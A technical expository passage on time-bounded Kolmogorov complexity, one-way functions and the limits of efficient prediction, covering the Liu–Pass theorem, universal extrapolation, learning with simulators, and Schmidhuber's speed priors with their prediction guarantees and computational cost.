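The cryptographic argument for asymmetry no longer works if programs may make lucky guesses. A program can then guess the seed, run the cipher and give up if the result differs from x, so it describes s in a few bits once x is given. Goldberg and colleagues prove that symmetry holds for typical pairs from any efficient random source if the programs may flip coins as well as guess. If symmetry held for every pair, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on top of NP, would collapse to one of its lower levels. Most complexity theorists expect no such collapse,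 so some pairs are probably still asymmetric.

### Coding theorems and programs that flip coins

The coding theorem links program length to probability. If a randomised procedure outputs x with probability δ, then K(x) is at most log2(1/δ) plus a constant that depends on the procedure. Suppose a procedure makes 10,000 coin flips per run and outputs x with probability 2^-100. Recording the flips that led to x would take 10,000 bits, but by the theorem x has a description of about 100 bits plus the code for the procedure. To decode this shorter description, a program can go through all 2^10,000 sequences of flips, work out how likely each output is, and give the likelier outputs shorter codes.

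No realistic time limit allows this. Lu and Oliveira report that a coding theorem for K^t is known only under a strong unproved assumption about replacing random choices with deterministic ones. Without that assumption, theorists have recovered parts of the theorem by changing what counts as a description.

One measure, rKt(x), is defined like Kt(x), except that the program may flip coins and must print x with probability at least two thirds. Another measure, pK^t(x), lets the sender and receiver share a random string w. It is the smallest k such that, for at least two thirds of all w, some k-bit program prints x from w within t steps. This program may depend on w, whereas rKt requires a single program that works for most coin flips.

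The shared string is enough for a full coding theorem, which Lu, Oliveira and Marius Zimand proved in 2022. In outline, the argument for the example uses two 10,000-bit numbers, a and b, read from w. Run number i of the procedure uses a × i + b in place of the coin flips, with arithmetic in a finite field so that the result also has 10,000 bits. Any two runs are independent, although all of them come from a and b. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that x fails to appear in the first 3 × 2^100 runs is at most one third. If x does appear, the number of a run that outputs it describes x in at most 102 bits, apart from the code for the procedure. The receiver computes a × i + b and carries out only that run.

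This method does not work for rKt, because the run number depends on w. The best proven bound for rKt is about 2 × log2(1/δ), or 200 bits in the example, plus smaller terms. Lu and Oliveira also report evidence, based on an assumption about very secure generators, that a fast encoder cannot do much better. *Equivalence Between Coding and Complexity Lower Bounds* (Hu, Lu and Oliveira, 2025) connects coding theorems to proofs that certain problems require a lot of computation, and such proofs are hard to find.

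Even so, some theorems have been proved for rKt but not for Kt. The best known bound on the Kt of n-bit primes is about n/2, but for any ε above zero, infinitely many primes have an rKt of at most n^ε. The proof uses a generator whose outputs fast tests, including primality tests, cannot distinguish from random numbers. Since roughly one in n random n-bit numbers is prime, at least one seed must produce a prime, and that seed serves as a description of the prime. Researchers have also proved that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can estimate rKt well, while the corresponding question for Kt is open.

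Finding a good rKt description is easier than recognising one. A fast randomised algorithm can take an n-bit string and list at most log n candidate descriptions, at least one of which is, with high probability, within a constant factor of the best. For a million-bit string, the list has at most about 20 entries. The algorithm does not break the cipher, because rKt allows decoding to take exponential time, so the algorithm can leave the search for the seed to the decoder.

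Most complexity theorists expect that random choices can be replaced with little extra computation. If so, pK^t and K^t differ by only a logarithmic term when K^t is allowed polynomially more time. The main advantage of pK^t is then that its theorems need fewer assumptions. Its chain rule still needs an assumption, and Lu and Oliveira give a version that holds if every NP problem is easy on typical inputs. Hirahara and Nanashima used a new chain rule for time-bounded information to show that, under the same kind of assumption, a general method of predicting sequences becomes computationally feasible.

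Whether these rules fail on typical data also depends on whether one-way functions exist. *One-Way Functions and pKt Complexity*, by Hirahara, Lu and Oliveira, uses pKt, which adds the logarithm of the running time to description length in the shared-randomness setting. It shows that one-way functions exist if and only if some efficient random source produces pairs that violate symmetry of information for pKt with non-negligible probability. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) proves that if one-way functions do not exist, then for nearly all data from any efficient source, the shortest randomised programs with a polynomial time limit have length within a logarithmic term of K, at least for infinitely many data lengths. A large and persistent gap between K and its randomised, time-limited version on such data would therefore imply that one-way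 functions exist.

Under a polynomial time limit, compression and betting may also stop giving the same measure of the information per bit in an infinite sequence. The program-length rate is the length of the shortest programs for the sequence's initial stretches, divided by the length of those stretches. The betting rate depends on how unfavourable the odds can become before no gambler betting on each next bit can win without limit. The two rates are equal for every sequence if time is unlimited, and also if only memory is limited to a polynomial amount. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues, 2024) proves that they can differ under polynomial time limits if one-way functions exist. Some sequences then have a betting rate close to 1 and a program-length rate close to 0, so short, fast programs print long stretches of a sequence on which no fast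 gambler can win much. *Resource bounded Kučera–Gács Theorems* (Nandakumar, S and Tiwari, 2026) shows that the program-length rate under the time limit still equals the number of bits that a fast program must read from some other sequence for each bit it prints.

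## One-way functions and the limits of efficient prediction

K^t doesn't count the computation needed to find a program, but a predictor has to either find one or predict without one. Whether a fast predictor can succeed on every sequence that a short, fast program produces depends on whether one-way functions exist.

### Easy to compute, hard to invert

A computer can multiply two 1,000-digit primes in far less than a second, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from the product in a practical time. A one-way function f has this kind of asymmetry by definition. Some polynomial-time algorithm computes f(x) from x, but any randomised polynomial-time algorithm that is given f(x) for a random n-bit x has only a small chance of finding an input with that output. For every k, that chance is below 1/n^k once n is large enough.

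Inverting a function is a search problem whose answers are easy to check, so a proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P differs from NP. The reverse may not hold, because P could differ from NP even if hard instances were rare, whereas a one-way function lets anyone generate hard instances together with their solutions.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but there are good candidates. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) mentions factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice problems, and notes that a quantum computer could break the first two. One-way functions are necessary and sufficient for private-key encryption, digital signatures and pseudorandom generators like the one that generated the fourth test string.

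Levin had already built a function that is at least weakly one-way if any one-way function exists. It reads the first log n bits of its input as a program, runs that program on the rest and returns the result. If a one-way function exists, a random input begins with its program with probability about 1/n, and the output is then hard to invert. This construction is artificial, so Liu and Pass looked for a natural problem whose difficulty determines whether one-way functions exist, and found that computing K^t is such a problem.

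### The Liu–Pass theorem

Let t be any polynomial with t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n for some constant ε above zero. Liu and Pass prove that the following two statements are equivalent:

- One-way functions exist.
- K^t is mildly hard on average. That is, for some polynomial p, every randomised polynomial-time algorithm fails to compute K^t(x) on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of the n-bit strings x, for all large n.

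Mild hardness is a weak requirement. If p(n) = n, a problem can still count as mildly hard when an algorithm succeeds on 999,999 out of every million strings that are a million bits long.

Estimating K^t is trivial for most strings. Very few strings have short programs, so if x is a million bits long, guessing that K^t(x) equals its length n is accurate to within about 20 bits for all but one in a million such strings. Yet an efficient algorithm that did even slightly better than this guess could break every one-way function. The hard part is recognizing the rare strings that have short, fast programs.

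One half of the proof shows that an algorithm for inverting functions can compute K^t. Every n-bit string has a program of at most n + c bits that prints it, where c is a constant. Let f be a function that takes a number ℓ, up to n + c, and a string of n + c bits. It runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t(n) steps, then returns ℓ and the program's output. The inverter searches for an input that f maps to (1, x), then (2, x) and so on. The first ℓ for which it finds one is K^t(x).

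The inverter only has to work on typical outputs of f, whereas x is a uniformly random string. The right ℓ comes up with probability 1/(n + c), and a random program of that length prints x with probability at least 2^-(n+c), compared with 2^-n for a uniform draw. The inverter's failure rate on uniform strings is therefore at most 2^c × (n + c) times its failure rate on outputs of f, which is still small if the rate on outputs of f is low enough. So if K^t is mildly hard, every efficient inverter must fail on a noticeable share of f's outputs. A standard construction by Andrew Yao then turns f into a full one-way function by applying it to many independent inputs.

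The other half starts with a pseudorandom generator, which can be built from any one-way function. Each of its outputs has a short, fast program made up of the seed and the generator's code, while random strings almost never have one. An algorithm that computed K^t correctly for every string would therefore distinguish the outputs from random strings and break the generator. But an algorithm that is right on most strings could be wrong on every output of the generator, because a generator with a 128-bit seed produces at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 strings that are a million bits long.

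Liu and Pass get around this with a generator that stretches its seed only slightly and loses almost none of the seed's randomness. Suppose the generator adds 40 bits and never gives the same output twice, so that one string in 2^40 is an output. An algorithm that errs on at most one string in 2^50 then errs on at most one output in 2^10, which is enough to break the generator. The number of added bits grows with log n, so for long strings it exceeds the fixed length of the generator's code, and the outputs are compressible. If the one-way function f gives every input a different output, such a generator can print f(s) followed by a few bits computed from s that no efficient algorithm can predict from f(s). For other functions, hashing compensates for the randomness that f loses.

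### The companion result for Kt

In 2021 Liu and Pass proved a similar theorem for Levin complexity. Computing Kt is mildly hard on average if and only if one-way functions exist, where the functions need only be hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths. The proof of this equivalence uses no unproved assumptions.

The result changes if the algorithm may never give a wrong answer and must instead answer "don't know" on the few strings whose Kt it cannot compute. Computing Kt under this rule is hard if and only if some problem solvable in exponential time has no efficient randomised algorithm. Almost all complexity theorists believe such problems exist. If allowing rare errors did not make Kt easier to compute, this much weaker assumption would imply that one-way functions exist.

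Allowing an algorithm to give a few wrong answers can make a large difference, as an example in Liu and Pass's 2020 paper shows. Take a random logical formula with n variables and 1,000n clauses of three variables each. Almost certainly, no assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies it, so an algorithm that always answers "unsatisfiable" is nearly always right. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for these formulas that is never wrong and seldom declines to answer.

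A proof that no polynomial-time algorithm computes K^t would settle P versus NP. A similar proof for Kt would imply only that some exponential-time problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, which is already known. According to the October 2026 survey by Goldberg and colleagues, no one has yet found such a proof for Kt.

### Sequences that defeat every fast predictor

A program of at most 2,000 bits prints the whole fourth test string in a fraction of a second, so by the bound for the universal prior M, the shortfalls of M's probabilities for the correct bits add up to less than 1,400 over the million bits. If one-way functions exist and the cipher behind the string is secure, a fast predictor gives the correct bit a probability of about one half each time, and its shortfalls add up to about 500,000. A fast predictor that did noticeably better could be used to distinguish the generator's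 output from coin flips, which would mean the cipher was not secure.

Restricting M to fast programs does not make its predictions practical to compute. A prior over programs of at most 2,000 bits and 10^8 steps would also predict the string almost perfectly, because one of those programs generated it. But computing the predictions would mean finding the seed or breaking the cipher in some other way, which nobody could do in a practical time. A preference for short, fast programs may therefore be correct about where the data come from and still be useless for prediction in practice.

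Secure cryptography also rules out easier kinds of learning. Goldberg and colleagues compare five tasks, which range from predicting arbitrary sequences to guessing, with accuracy only slightly above one half, the labels that a randomly chosen small circuit gives to random inputs. They prove that even this last task is infeasible in general if one-way functions exist. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, which is selected from a family by a secret key and looks random to anyone without the key. A learner that predicted the function's value on a new input slightly better than chance could be used to distinguish it from a truly random function.

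This impossibility is compatible with the practical success of machine learning, because it applies to methods that must work for every small circuit, or at least for random choices from any efficiently generated family. Practical systems need to work only on the data people give them, which is much more structured.

### Prediction by inverting programs

If one-way functions do not exist, cryptography fails and prediction becomes much easier. To see why, let Q^t(x) be the probability that a universal machine prints x when run for t steps on t random bits. Q^t is a time-limited version of M, and we can sample from it quickly. Conditioning it on data is difficult, because to predict the continuation of x we need a random program from among those whose output starts with x.

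Finding such a program means inverting the function that turns programs into outputs. Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed in 1989 that if every function can be inverted efficiently, one can also pick nearly at random from the inputs that produce a given output. A predictor can then pick a program in this way from those that reproduce the data, run it further and predict its next symbol. Impagliazzo and Levin suggested in 1990 that this "universal extrapolation" is possible exactly when one-way functions do not exist, but gave few details.

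Hirahara and Nanashima worked out the method and its guarantees in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023). They consider a source that starts in a hidden state of s bits, drawn by a fast random process, and then uses a fast program to emit symbols and update its state. One-way functions do not exist if and only if an efficient algorithm can learn to predict every such source without knowing its code. The algorithm needs on the order of s/(ε²δ) symbols to bring its predicted probabilities within ε of the true ones, except with probability δ. With a 128-bit state and ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 128,000 symbols, times a constant.

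The running time grows exponentially with computational depth, log2(1/Q^t(x)) − K(x), which is the extra description length that the time limit imposes. (Logical depth is a running time.) A fast random source produces a string of computational depth greater than k with probability at most about t/2^k, so for typical data the depth is of order log t and the running time is polynomial. The guarantee does not cover every individual source, because someone could build into a program a string that took an enormous computation to find, and the predictor might then take too long.

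### A guarantee for every short, fast source

Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, removed this exception by making a stronger assumption. They assume that an efficient randomised algorithm can take any string x of n bits and return a number between K(x) and K^t(x) + O(log n). Being able to invert functions on typical outputs is not known to give such an algorithm, because the estimate must be good for every string. The assumption holds if every NP problem is easy on typical inputs.

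In their survey, Goldberg and colleagues explain the method by comparing it with Solomonoff's original argument, extended to sources that make random choices. The length of the source's program limits the total error, as in M's bound for a single fixed sequence. For a program of s bits, the expected logarithm of the ratio between the source's probability for the sequence and the prior's is at most about s bits. The average error over m symbols is therefore at most about s/m bits. Pinsker's inequality limits how far apart two distributions can be when this logarithmic error is small, so on the order of s/(ε²δ) symbols are enough.

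Most of this argument still holds if Q^t replaces the prior, but predicting directly from the whole history may take time exponential in s. Hirahara and Nanashima therefore divide the sequence into blocks. To predict a symbol, they give the candidate programs all earlier blocks as free input, called advice, and require them to reproduce only the part of the current block seen so far. A hard-to-compute string built into the source soon appears in the advice, where later programs can read it. The total computational depth of the blocks is at most on the order of s, plus log t for each block. With enough blocks, a typical block therefore has depth of order log t, and the search takes polynomial time for a fixed δ.

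Each new block also adds about log t bits of error, because the predictor starts with a new program. Single-symbol blocks would therefore be useless. With a block length of about log t/(ε²δ) symbols, the added error per symbol is small enough, and the method needs at most a constant factor more data than Solomonoff's.

The running time of this version is t raised to a power proportional to 1/δ. A more complicated version runs in time polynomial in all the parameters but needs far more data. When each symbol is a single bit, it needs on the order of s/(ε^6 δ^5) symbols, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a 1,000-bit source and ε = δ = 0.1, the first version needs about a million symbols and the second about 10^14. Goldberg and colleagues pose the problem of matching the first version's data requirement in time polynomial in all the parameters.

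Hirahara and Nanashima also prove a result that needs no assumption. They construct a family of polynomial-time predictors that is optimal in a limited sense. If any efficient algorithm predicts the next bit of a source to within a fixed accuracy, one of their predictors does too. These predictable sources are exactly the ones that short, fast programs can compress well block by block, using earlier blocks as advice. The construction resembles Levin's universal search and, like it, may be far too slow to use. The predictors would also fail on the cipher's output, as would any other fast method.

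Nobody knows which of these cases describes the world, although most cryptographers expect one-way functions to exist. In an intermediate case, which Impagliazzo named Pessiland, NP problems are hard on typical inputs but one-way functions do not exist. Optimisation and planning would then be hard in general, but prediction of the kind in the 2023 paper would be feasible. Hirahara and Nanashima therefore suggested the name "Learnabilica". *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Nanashima and Hirahara, 2026) describes ruling out this world as an open problem. The October survey lists another open problem, whether an efficient method of estimating K^t would make NP problems easy on typical inputs.

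### Learning labels without predicting the data

A learner may only need to predict a label for each item in a sequence, not the items themselves. In each round it sees an item, such as a patient's test results, guesses a yes-or-no label and then learns the correct one. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner can sometimes predict the labels well even if the items come from a process that no fast algorithm can predict.

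The result depends on the VC dimension of the class of labelling rules, which is the largest number of items that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules that answer "yes" above some cutoff between 0 and 1 have VC dimension 1, because they can give either label to any single number but cannot label a smaller number "yes" and a larger one "no". Such rules are easy to learn if the numbers are independent draws from one distribution. But an opponent who chooses the numbers can make the learner guess blindly in every round by always picking one in the middle of the range where the cutoff might still be.

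Voitovych and colleagues replace this opponent with any process that a program can sample in polynomial time, even if later items depend strongly on earlier ones. The learner, which does not know the process, draws samples from a universal distribution. Drawing a sample amounts to choosing a random program, giving it random bits and running it for a limited time. If the real process has a sampling program of k bits, the universal distribution gives each sequence at least about 1/(2^k × k²) of its true probability.

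The learner draws about T items from this simulator and lists every way the class can label them. A class of VC dimension d allows at most on the order of T^d labellings. The learner fits one predictor to each labelling, and in the real rounds it chooses among the predictors at random, giving less weight to those that have made more mistakes. On typical sequences from the simulator, the best predictor makes about d mistakes. The real probability of a sequence is at most about 2^k × k² times its probability under the simulator, so on the real process the best predictor's expected number of mistakes is at most about d × 2^k × k². Learning which predictor to follow adds on the order of d × log T mistakes. The total bounds the regret, which is the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule in the class.

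The method works because it avoids computing the probability of a sequence or continuing one it has partly seen, which are both hard for the universal distribution if one-way functions exist. In the cipher example, anyone can pick a random seed and generate a fresh string, but continuing someone else's string requires breaking the cipher. The random bits a process uses, such as a fresh seed, add nothing to k.

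For a fixed process, the bound on regret grows as log T, so the share of wrong guesses tends to zero. The running time is polynomial in T for a fixed d, given a subroutine that finds a rule to fit any consistent set of labels. As with universal search, the weakness is a large constant. For k = 20 and d = 1, 2^k × k² is about 400 million. For a sampling program of 1,000 bits, the bound is too large to be useful for any sequence people could observe. An algorithm that takes exponential time in T reduces this term to about d × k.

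The guarantee also requires the labelling function to be fixed before the process generates any items, so that it cannot respond to the learner's guesses, and to belong to the class the learner considers. Voitovych and colleagues prove that membership in the class is essential if the learner can only draw complete, fresh sequences from a simulator. Even for cutoff rules and a perfect simulator, for any finite number of samples, some process and some labelling function outside the class force regret proportional to T. With independent data, the lack of a perfect rule in the class slows learning but does not prevent it.

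A learner can overcome this limit if the simulator can also continue the sequence seen so far. Even if no rule in the class fits perfectly, the learner's regret is then on the order of √(d × T × (1 + D)), where D measures how far the simulator is from the real process. For the universal distribution, fast continuation is impossible if one-way functions exist. Voitovych and colleagues show that fast continuation is feasible for some more structured families, such as systems whose state changes by a fixed but unknown linear rule plus Gaussian noise.

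## Speed priors: definitions, prediction guarantees and cost

A speed prior gives some weight to every program that reproduces the data, but less to programs that take longer. The time-limited prior Q^t, by contrast, ignores every program that runs past a limit fixed in advance. Schmidhuber proposed the first speed prior, S_Fast, in *The Speed Prior* (2002). In 2016 Filan and colleagues added a variant, S_Kt, and proved bounds on how well both priors predict and how long they take to compute.

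### Schmidhuber's postulate

Schmidhuber assumes that a machine generated the data deterministically, so even apparent noise comes from a program. This is a stronger assumption than Solomonoff's, which requires only that the probabilities be computable. Because the machine's resources are limited, *The New AI* postulates that the strings no method can compute within time t have a total prior probability at most inversely proportional to t. If the constant of proportionality is 1, all strings that take more than 2^60 steps have a total probability of at most 2^-60, about one in 10^18.

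On the website Serious Science, Schmidhuber calls the prior a "quite reasonable way of translating resource limitations into a priori probabilities". Limited resources alone do not imply the rate 1/t, because the rate depends on how a machine divides its effort among computations of different sizes. The rate 1/t fits a machine that spends the same total effort on every size, so that runs of a billion steps are a thousand times rarer than runs of a million.

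S_Fast comes from a procedure that guesses a program and a running time by tossing a fair coin:

1. Start with a budget of one step.
2. Whenever the number of steps executed exceeds the budget, toss the coin. Heads doubles the budget and tails ends the run.
3. Whenever the program needs a new bit, toss the coin to choose the bit, and halve the budget.

S_Fast(x) is the probability that the output starts with x. For example, suppose a 3-bit program prints x in 8 steps. The coin produces its three bits with probability 1/8. Reading each bit halves the step budget, so the budget must double six times to allow 8 steps, which happens with probability 1/64. The program adds 1/8 × 1/64 = 1/512 to S_Fast(x). In general, a program of L bits that takes t steps adds about 2^-L × 2^-L / t. The factor 2^-L appears twice because each bit must be guessed correctly and also halves the budget.

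The procedure usually stops quickly, but its expected running time is infinite. Each doubling of the running time is about half as likely as the previous one, so the rare long runs add as much to the average as the common short ones.

### Two priors and two programs

Schmidhuber also defined S_Fast through the phases of universal search:

S_Fast(x) = sum over all phases i of 2^-i × (sum of 2^-|p|, over the programs p that print x in phase i)

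Filan and colleagues showed that this equals the simpler sum below up to a constant factor. They also proposed S_Kt as a more direct way to penalize running time. Here t(p, x) is the number of steps program p takes to print x.

S_Kt(x) = sum of 2^-|p| / t(p, x)

S_Fast(x) ≈ sum of 2^-2|p| / t(p, x)

Program p first prints x in a phase whose number i is about |p| + log2 t, so 2^-i is about 2^-|p| / t. Multiplying this by the second factor, 2^-|p|, gives 2^-2|p| / t. The program prints x again in every later phase, but 2^-i halves each time, so the later phases together only double the total.

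Suppose program A is 100 bits long and prints the data in 2^60 steps, while program B is 130 bits long and prints the same data in 2^20 steps.

| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2^-100 | 2^-130 | favours A by 2^30 |
| S_Kt | 2^-160 | 2^-150 | favours B by 2^10 |
| S_Fast | 2^-260 | 2^-280 | favours A by 2^20 |

Despite its name, S_Fast prefers A, which takes about a trillion times as long as B. Under S_Kt, a program that is one bit longer gets the same weight if it runs twice as fast. Under S_Fast, it has to run four times as fast. B is 30 bits longer than A, so to match A's weight under S_Fast it would have to run 2^60 times as fast as A, which means finishing in a single step. If A predicts that the next bit is 0 and B predicts that it is 1, an observer who considers only these two programs will favor 1 by about 1,000 to 1 under S_Kt, and 0 by about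 a million to 1 under S_Fast. Both priors satisfy Schmidhuber's postulate, so the postulate alone does not determine which program's prediction to favor.

S_Kt satisfies the postulate. If a string takes more than t steps to compute, every program p that prints it has a weight below 2^-|p| / t. By Kraft's inequality, the terms 2^-|p| add up to at most one, so the total weight of all such strings is at most 1/t.

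The priors also favor fast programs more strongly as the amount of data grows. If some program prints the first n bits of a sequence within f(n) steps, and g(n) grows faster than f(n), then the share of the weight on programs that take more than g(n) steps tends to zero. Schmidhuber proved this for S_Fast. Filan and colleagues proved it for S_Kt, and in 2016 they knew of no other priors that had this property and satisfied the postulate.

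The preference may appear only after a lot of data. Suppose A and B keep printing the same sequence, and A takes n^2 steps for the first n bits while B takes n. S_Kt gives A 2^30 / n times the weight of B, so B overtakes A after about a billion bits. S_Fast gives A 2^60 / n times the weight of B, so B needs about a billion times as much data to overtake A.

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) compares the probabilities that three priors assign to further progress in compressing some data after a period without any. Under the speed prior, that probability is close to zero, so an observer who believes in a speed prior has little reason to expect a long search to find a better explanation.

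### Guarantees for deterministic sequences

Both priors predict well if a short, fast program generates the data. Suppose a program p takes t steps to print the first n bits of a sequence. S_Kt then gives these bits a weight of at least 2^-|p| / t. A predictor that always picks the bit with the higher probability under S_Kt is wrong only when the correct bit had a probability of at most one half, so each error at least halves the weight of the sequence so far. Since the weight never falls below 2^-|p| / t, the predictor makes at most |p| + log2 t errors on these n bits. The limit for S_Fast is 2|p| + log2 t.

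If t grows as a polynomial in n, log2 t grows in proportion to log n, so both predictors make only logarithmically many errors. Filan and colleagues derived these results from a general theorem about prediction losses. The table shows the results of applying the direct argument to the test strings, using the upper ends of the earlier estimates of program length.

| String (one million bits) | Most errors under M | Under S_Kt | Under S_Fast |
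|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 100 | 120 | 220 |
| Rule 30, centre column | 300 | 340 | 640 |
| Binary digits of pi | 500 | 535 | 1,035 |
| Cryptographic generator, 128-bit seed | 2,000 | 2,030 | 4,030 |

Random guessing would produce about 500,000 errors on each string. The time penalty adds at most 40 errors to the limit for any of these strings, and the limit stays below half a per cent even with the double penalty on length. For the coin flips, all three limits exceed a million errors, so they guarantee nothing.

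### Guarantees for random sources

Many sources are random, or at least look random to any practical observer. For these, it is fair to compare a predictor with one that knows the true probabilities. Before 2016, the only guarantee for S_Fast concerned sources that resemble the prior. According to *The New AI*, a computable approximation of S_Fast predicts almost as well as the true distribution if S_Fast gives every string at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. This covers a generator that is somewhat less efficient than the reference machine. It does not cover a fair coin, because each sequence of n flips has probability 2^-n and S_Fast gives most of them a weight of only about 2^-2n.

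Filan and colleagues proved a much broader guarantee for S_Kt. It holds for every source whose probabilities a polynomial-time algorithm can compute to within a constant factor. At each step the predictor suffers a loss between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a wrong bit and 0 for a correct one. If L is the informed predictor's expected total loss over n steps, the S_Kt predictor's expected loss exceeds it by at most

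2D + 2 × √(L × D)

where D is the average, over sequences from the source, of the natural logarithm of the true probability divided by the S_Kt weight. The theorem shows that D grows only as log n. Since L is at most n, the excess loss is at worst of order √(n log n), and the excess per prediction tends to zero.

The main step in the proof is to show that likely strings have short, fast programs. For example, if a source emits 1 with probability 0.9, we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into a part of width 0.1 for strings that start with 0 and one of width 0.9 for strings that start with 1, then divide each part again in the same proportions, and so on. A program is a list of binary digits that locates a point in the interval. The machine prints a bit as soon as the digits it has read determine which part contains the point. A string of probability μ gets a part of width μ, and some block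 of binary digits always specifies an interval that lies inside that part and is at least a quarter as wide. The string therefore has a program of at most log2(1/μ) + 2 bits, plus a fixed amount of code.

Decoding takes polynomial time because the machine only has to compute two probabilities for each bit it prints and track the interval. The S_Kt weight of a typical string is therefore at least its true probability divided by a polynomial in n, whose logarithm is of order log n. The choice of machine has little effect on this bound. A machine that squares all running times changes the polynomial and can double the logarithmic term, but the bound keeps the same form.

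The constants in D depend on the source, and D is large when the program is long. Suppose D is 100 and the informed predictor makes 100,000 errors in a million predictions, as it would for the source that emits 1 with probability 0.9. The S_Kt predictor then makes at most about 6,500 more errors.

The proof fails for S_Fast because penalizing length twice squares the true probability. For the same source, a typical string of a million bits has a shortest description of about 469,000 bits, which S_Fast counts twice. This adds about 325,000 to D and raises the bound on the excess loss to slightly more than the total number of predictions, which is one million.

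Filan and colleagues suspect that no comparable guarantee holds for S_Fast, but the failed proof does not show that it predicts badly. Roughly, if the squaring carries over to single predictions, odds of 9 to 1 would become 81 to 1. S_Fast would then still predict the more likely bit but be far too confident, which matters when the stakes depend on the odds. The missing guarantee is less of a problem under Schmidhuber's assumption that all data come from deterministic programs, because the logarithmic limit on errors then applies whenever the program runs in polynomial time.

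### The cost of computing the priors

Unlike M, both speed priors are computable to any desired accuracy, and S_Fast takes less time to compute. Running the phases of universal search in order and adding up their contributions approximates S_Fast(x) for a string x of n bits. After k phases, the remaining phases add at most 2^-k. A program that copies x makes S_Fast(x) at least about 2^-2n, up to a polynomial factor, so slightly more than 2n phases are enough. Together they take about 2^2n steps, again up to a polynomial factor. For a 50-bit string, 2^100 steps would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

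For S_Kt the same method takes doubly exponential time, because long programs that finish quickly can still add noticeably to the sum. In the worst case, all 2^(k+1) programs of k + 1 bits print x in k + 1 steps, the minimum time to read them, and together they add 1/(k + 1) to S_Kt(x). This remainder shrinks so slowly that the number of phases has to grow in proportion to 1/S_Kt(x), or roughly 2^n, and each phase takes about twice as long as the one before. There are 1,024 strings of 10 bits, so at least one has an S_Kt value of 1/1,024 or less. For that string the method needs more than 2,000 phases, and the last one takes over 2^2,000 steps.

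The second penalty on length makes long programs negligible, so S_Fast takes less computation, but the penalty also removes the known guarantee for random sources.

Both priors are faster to compute on data x that some program prints in polynomial time. Approximating S_Fast then takes polynomial time, because the generating program gives x a large weight and the search can stop early. Predicting the next bit also requires approximating the weight of x followed by the wrong bit. A program can print this string by running the generating program for n bits and appending the wrong one. It needs about 2 × log2 n bits to specify n, and since S_Fast counts these bits twice, they multiply the computation time by n^4.

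The polynomial also contains a factor of 2^(2|p|), which is about 10^60 for a 100-bit program. For the cipher's output, the factor is at least 2^2,000, so the result gives no practical way to predict that output. For S_Kt, the known method still takes exponential time on such data.

A quantum computer would only moderately reduce the time needed to compute a speed prior. In *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied a simplified speed prior for n-bit strings that includes only programs of exactly n bits. They estimate that an ordinary computer needs on the order of n^4 × 2^n steps to compute this prior, and that a quantum method for counting solutions reduces this to n^4 × 2^(n/2). For 100 bits, this cuts the number of steps from about 10^38 to 10^23. The estimates apply only to the simplified prior because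 they allow each program at most n^2 steps, while Schmidhuber's phases would give the same programs exponentially more time.

Catt and Hutter also describe a quantum method that takes polynomial time for a fixed absolute error. However, a string's prior probability may be as small as 2^-n, and making the error smaller than that again takes exponential time. They conjecture that computing the simplified prior is as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. If so, a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for it would be very surprising.

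### A sequence built to defeat the predictor

Filan and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate either prior to within a fixed percentage. Their proof does not assume that one-way functions exist or that P differs from NP.

Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm could approximate S_Kt. One could then use it to build a sequence bit by bit, always writing the bit that the approximation makes less likely. The predictor based on the approximation would get every bit wrong. But a short program containing the algorithm would print this sequence in polynomial time, so by the guarantee for deterministic sequences the S_Kt predictor can make only logarithmically many errors on it. The guarantee also covers the approximation, since an error of a fixed percentage adds only a constant to D. This is a contradiction, so the algorithm cannot exist. The same argument works for S_Fast.

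More generally, a predictor that succeeds on every sequence in a class must be too hard to compute for its own adversarial sequence to fall within that class. M predicts every computable sequence, so M is not computable. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this kind of construction in 1963 to argue against general rules of induction.

The damage the adversarial sequence can do depends on how long it takes to build. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that building one against M requires waiting for the slowest programs of a given length to halt, which takes longer than any computable function of the length. They compare this with an approximation of M that runs all programs side by side and gives a fraction 2^-n of the time to those that start with a particular n bits. The approximation competes with every short,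 fast predictor, but its running time exceeds the predictor's by a factor exponential in the predictor's length.

Approximating M by stopping the computation early adds no time penalty to the prior. Slow programs count for less only because they have not finished when the computation stops. A reasoner who wants to save computing time can therefore keep M as the ideal and stop early, without adopting S_Fast or S_Kt as a belief about the world. Schmidhuber's argument goes further than saving computing time. It is about where data come from, and he used the speed prior to make forecasts about physics.

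### Predictors with limits fixed in advance

A predictor can run in polynomial time if it only has to succeed on a smaller class of sources. Vovk (1989), in *Prediction of Stochastic Sequences*, studied how to estimate the probability of the next bit when the mechanism that generates the sequence is sufficiently simple. As Filan and colleagues describe the result, two limits define the class, one on the length of the mechanism's program in bits and one on the time it may take to compute a string's probability. Both are functions of the string's length n. If the first limit grows as log n and the second as a polynomial, and both are easy to compute, a single polynomial-time predictor succeeds on every source within them.

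The limit on program length keeps the number of candidates small. For example, a limit of 2 × log2 n bits allows only about n^2 programs. The limit also keeps Vovk's result consistent with cryptography. The generator behind the fourth test string needs at least about 1,000 bits, and a limit of 2 × log2 n bits reaches that length only when the sequence is 2^500 bits long.

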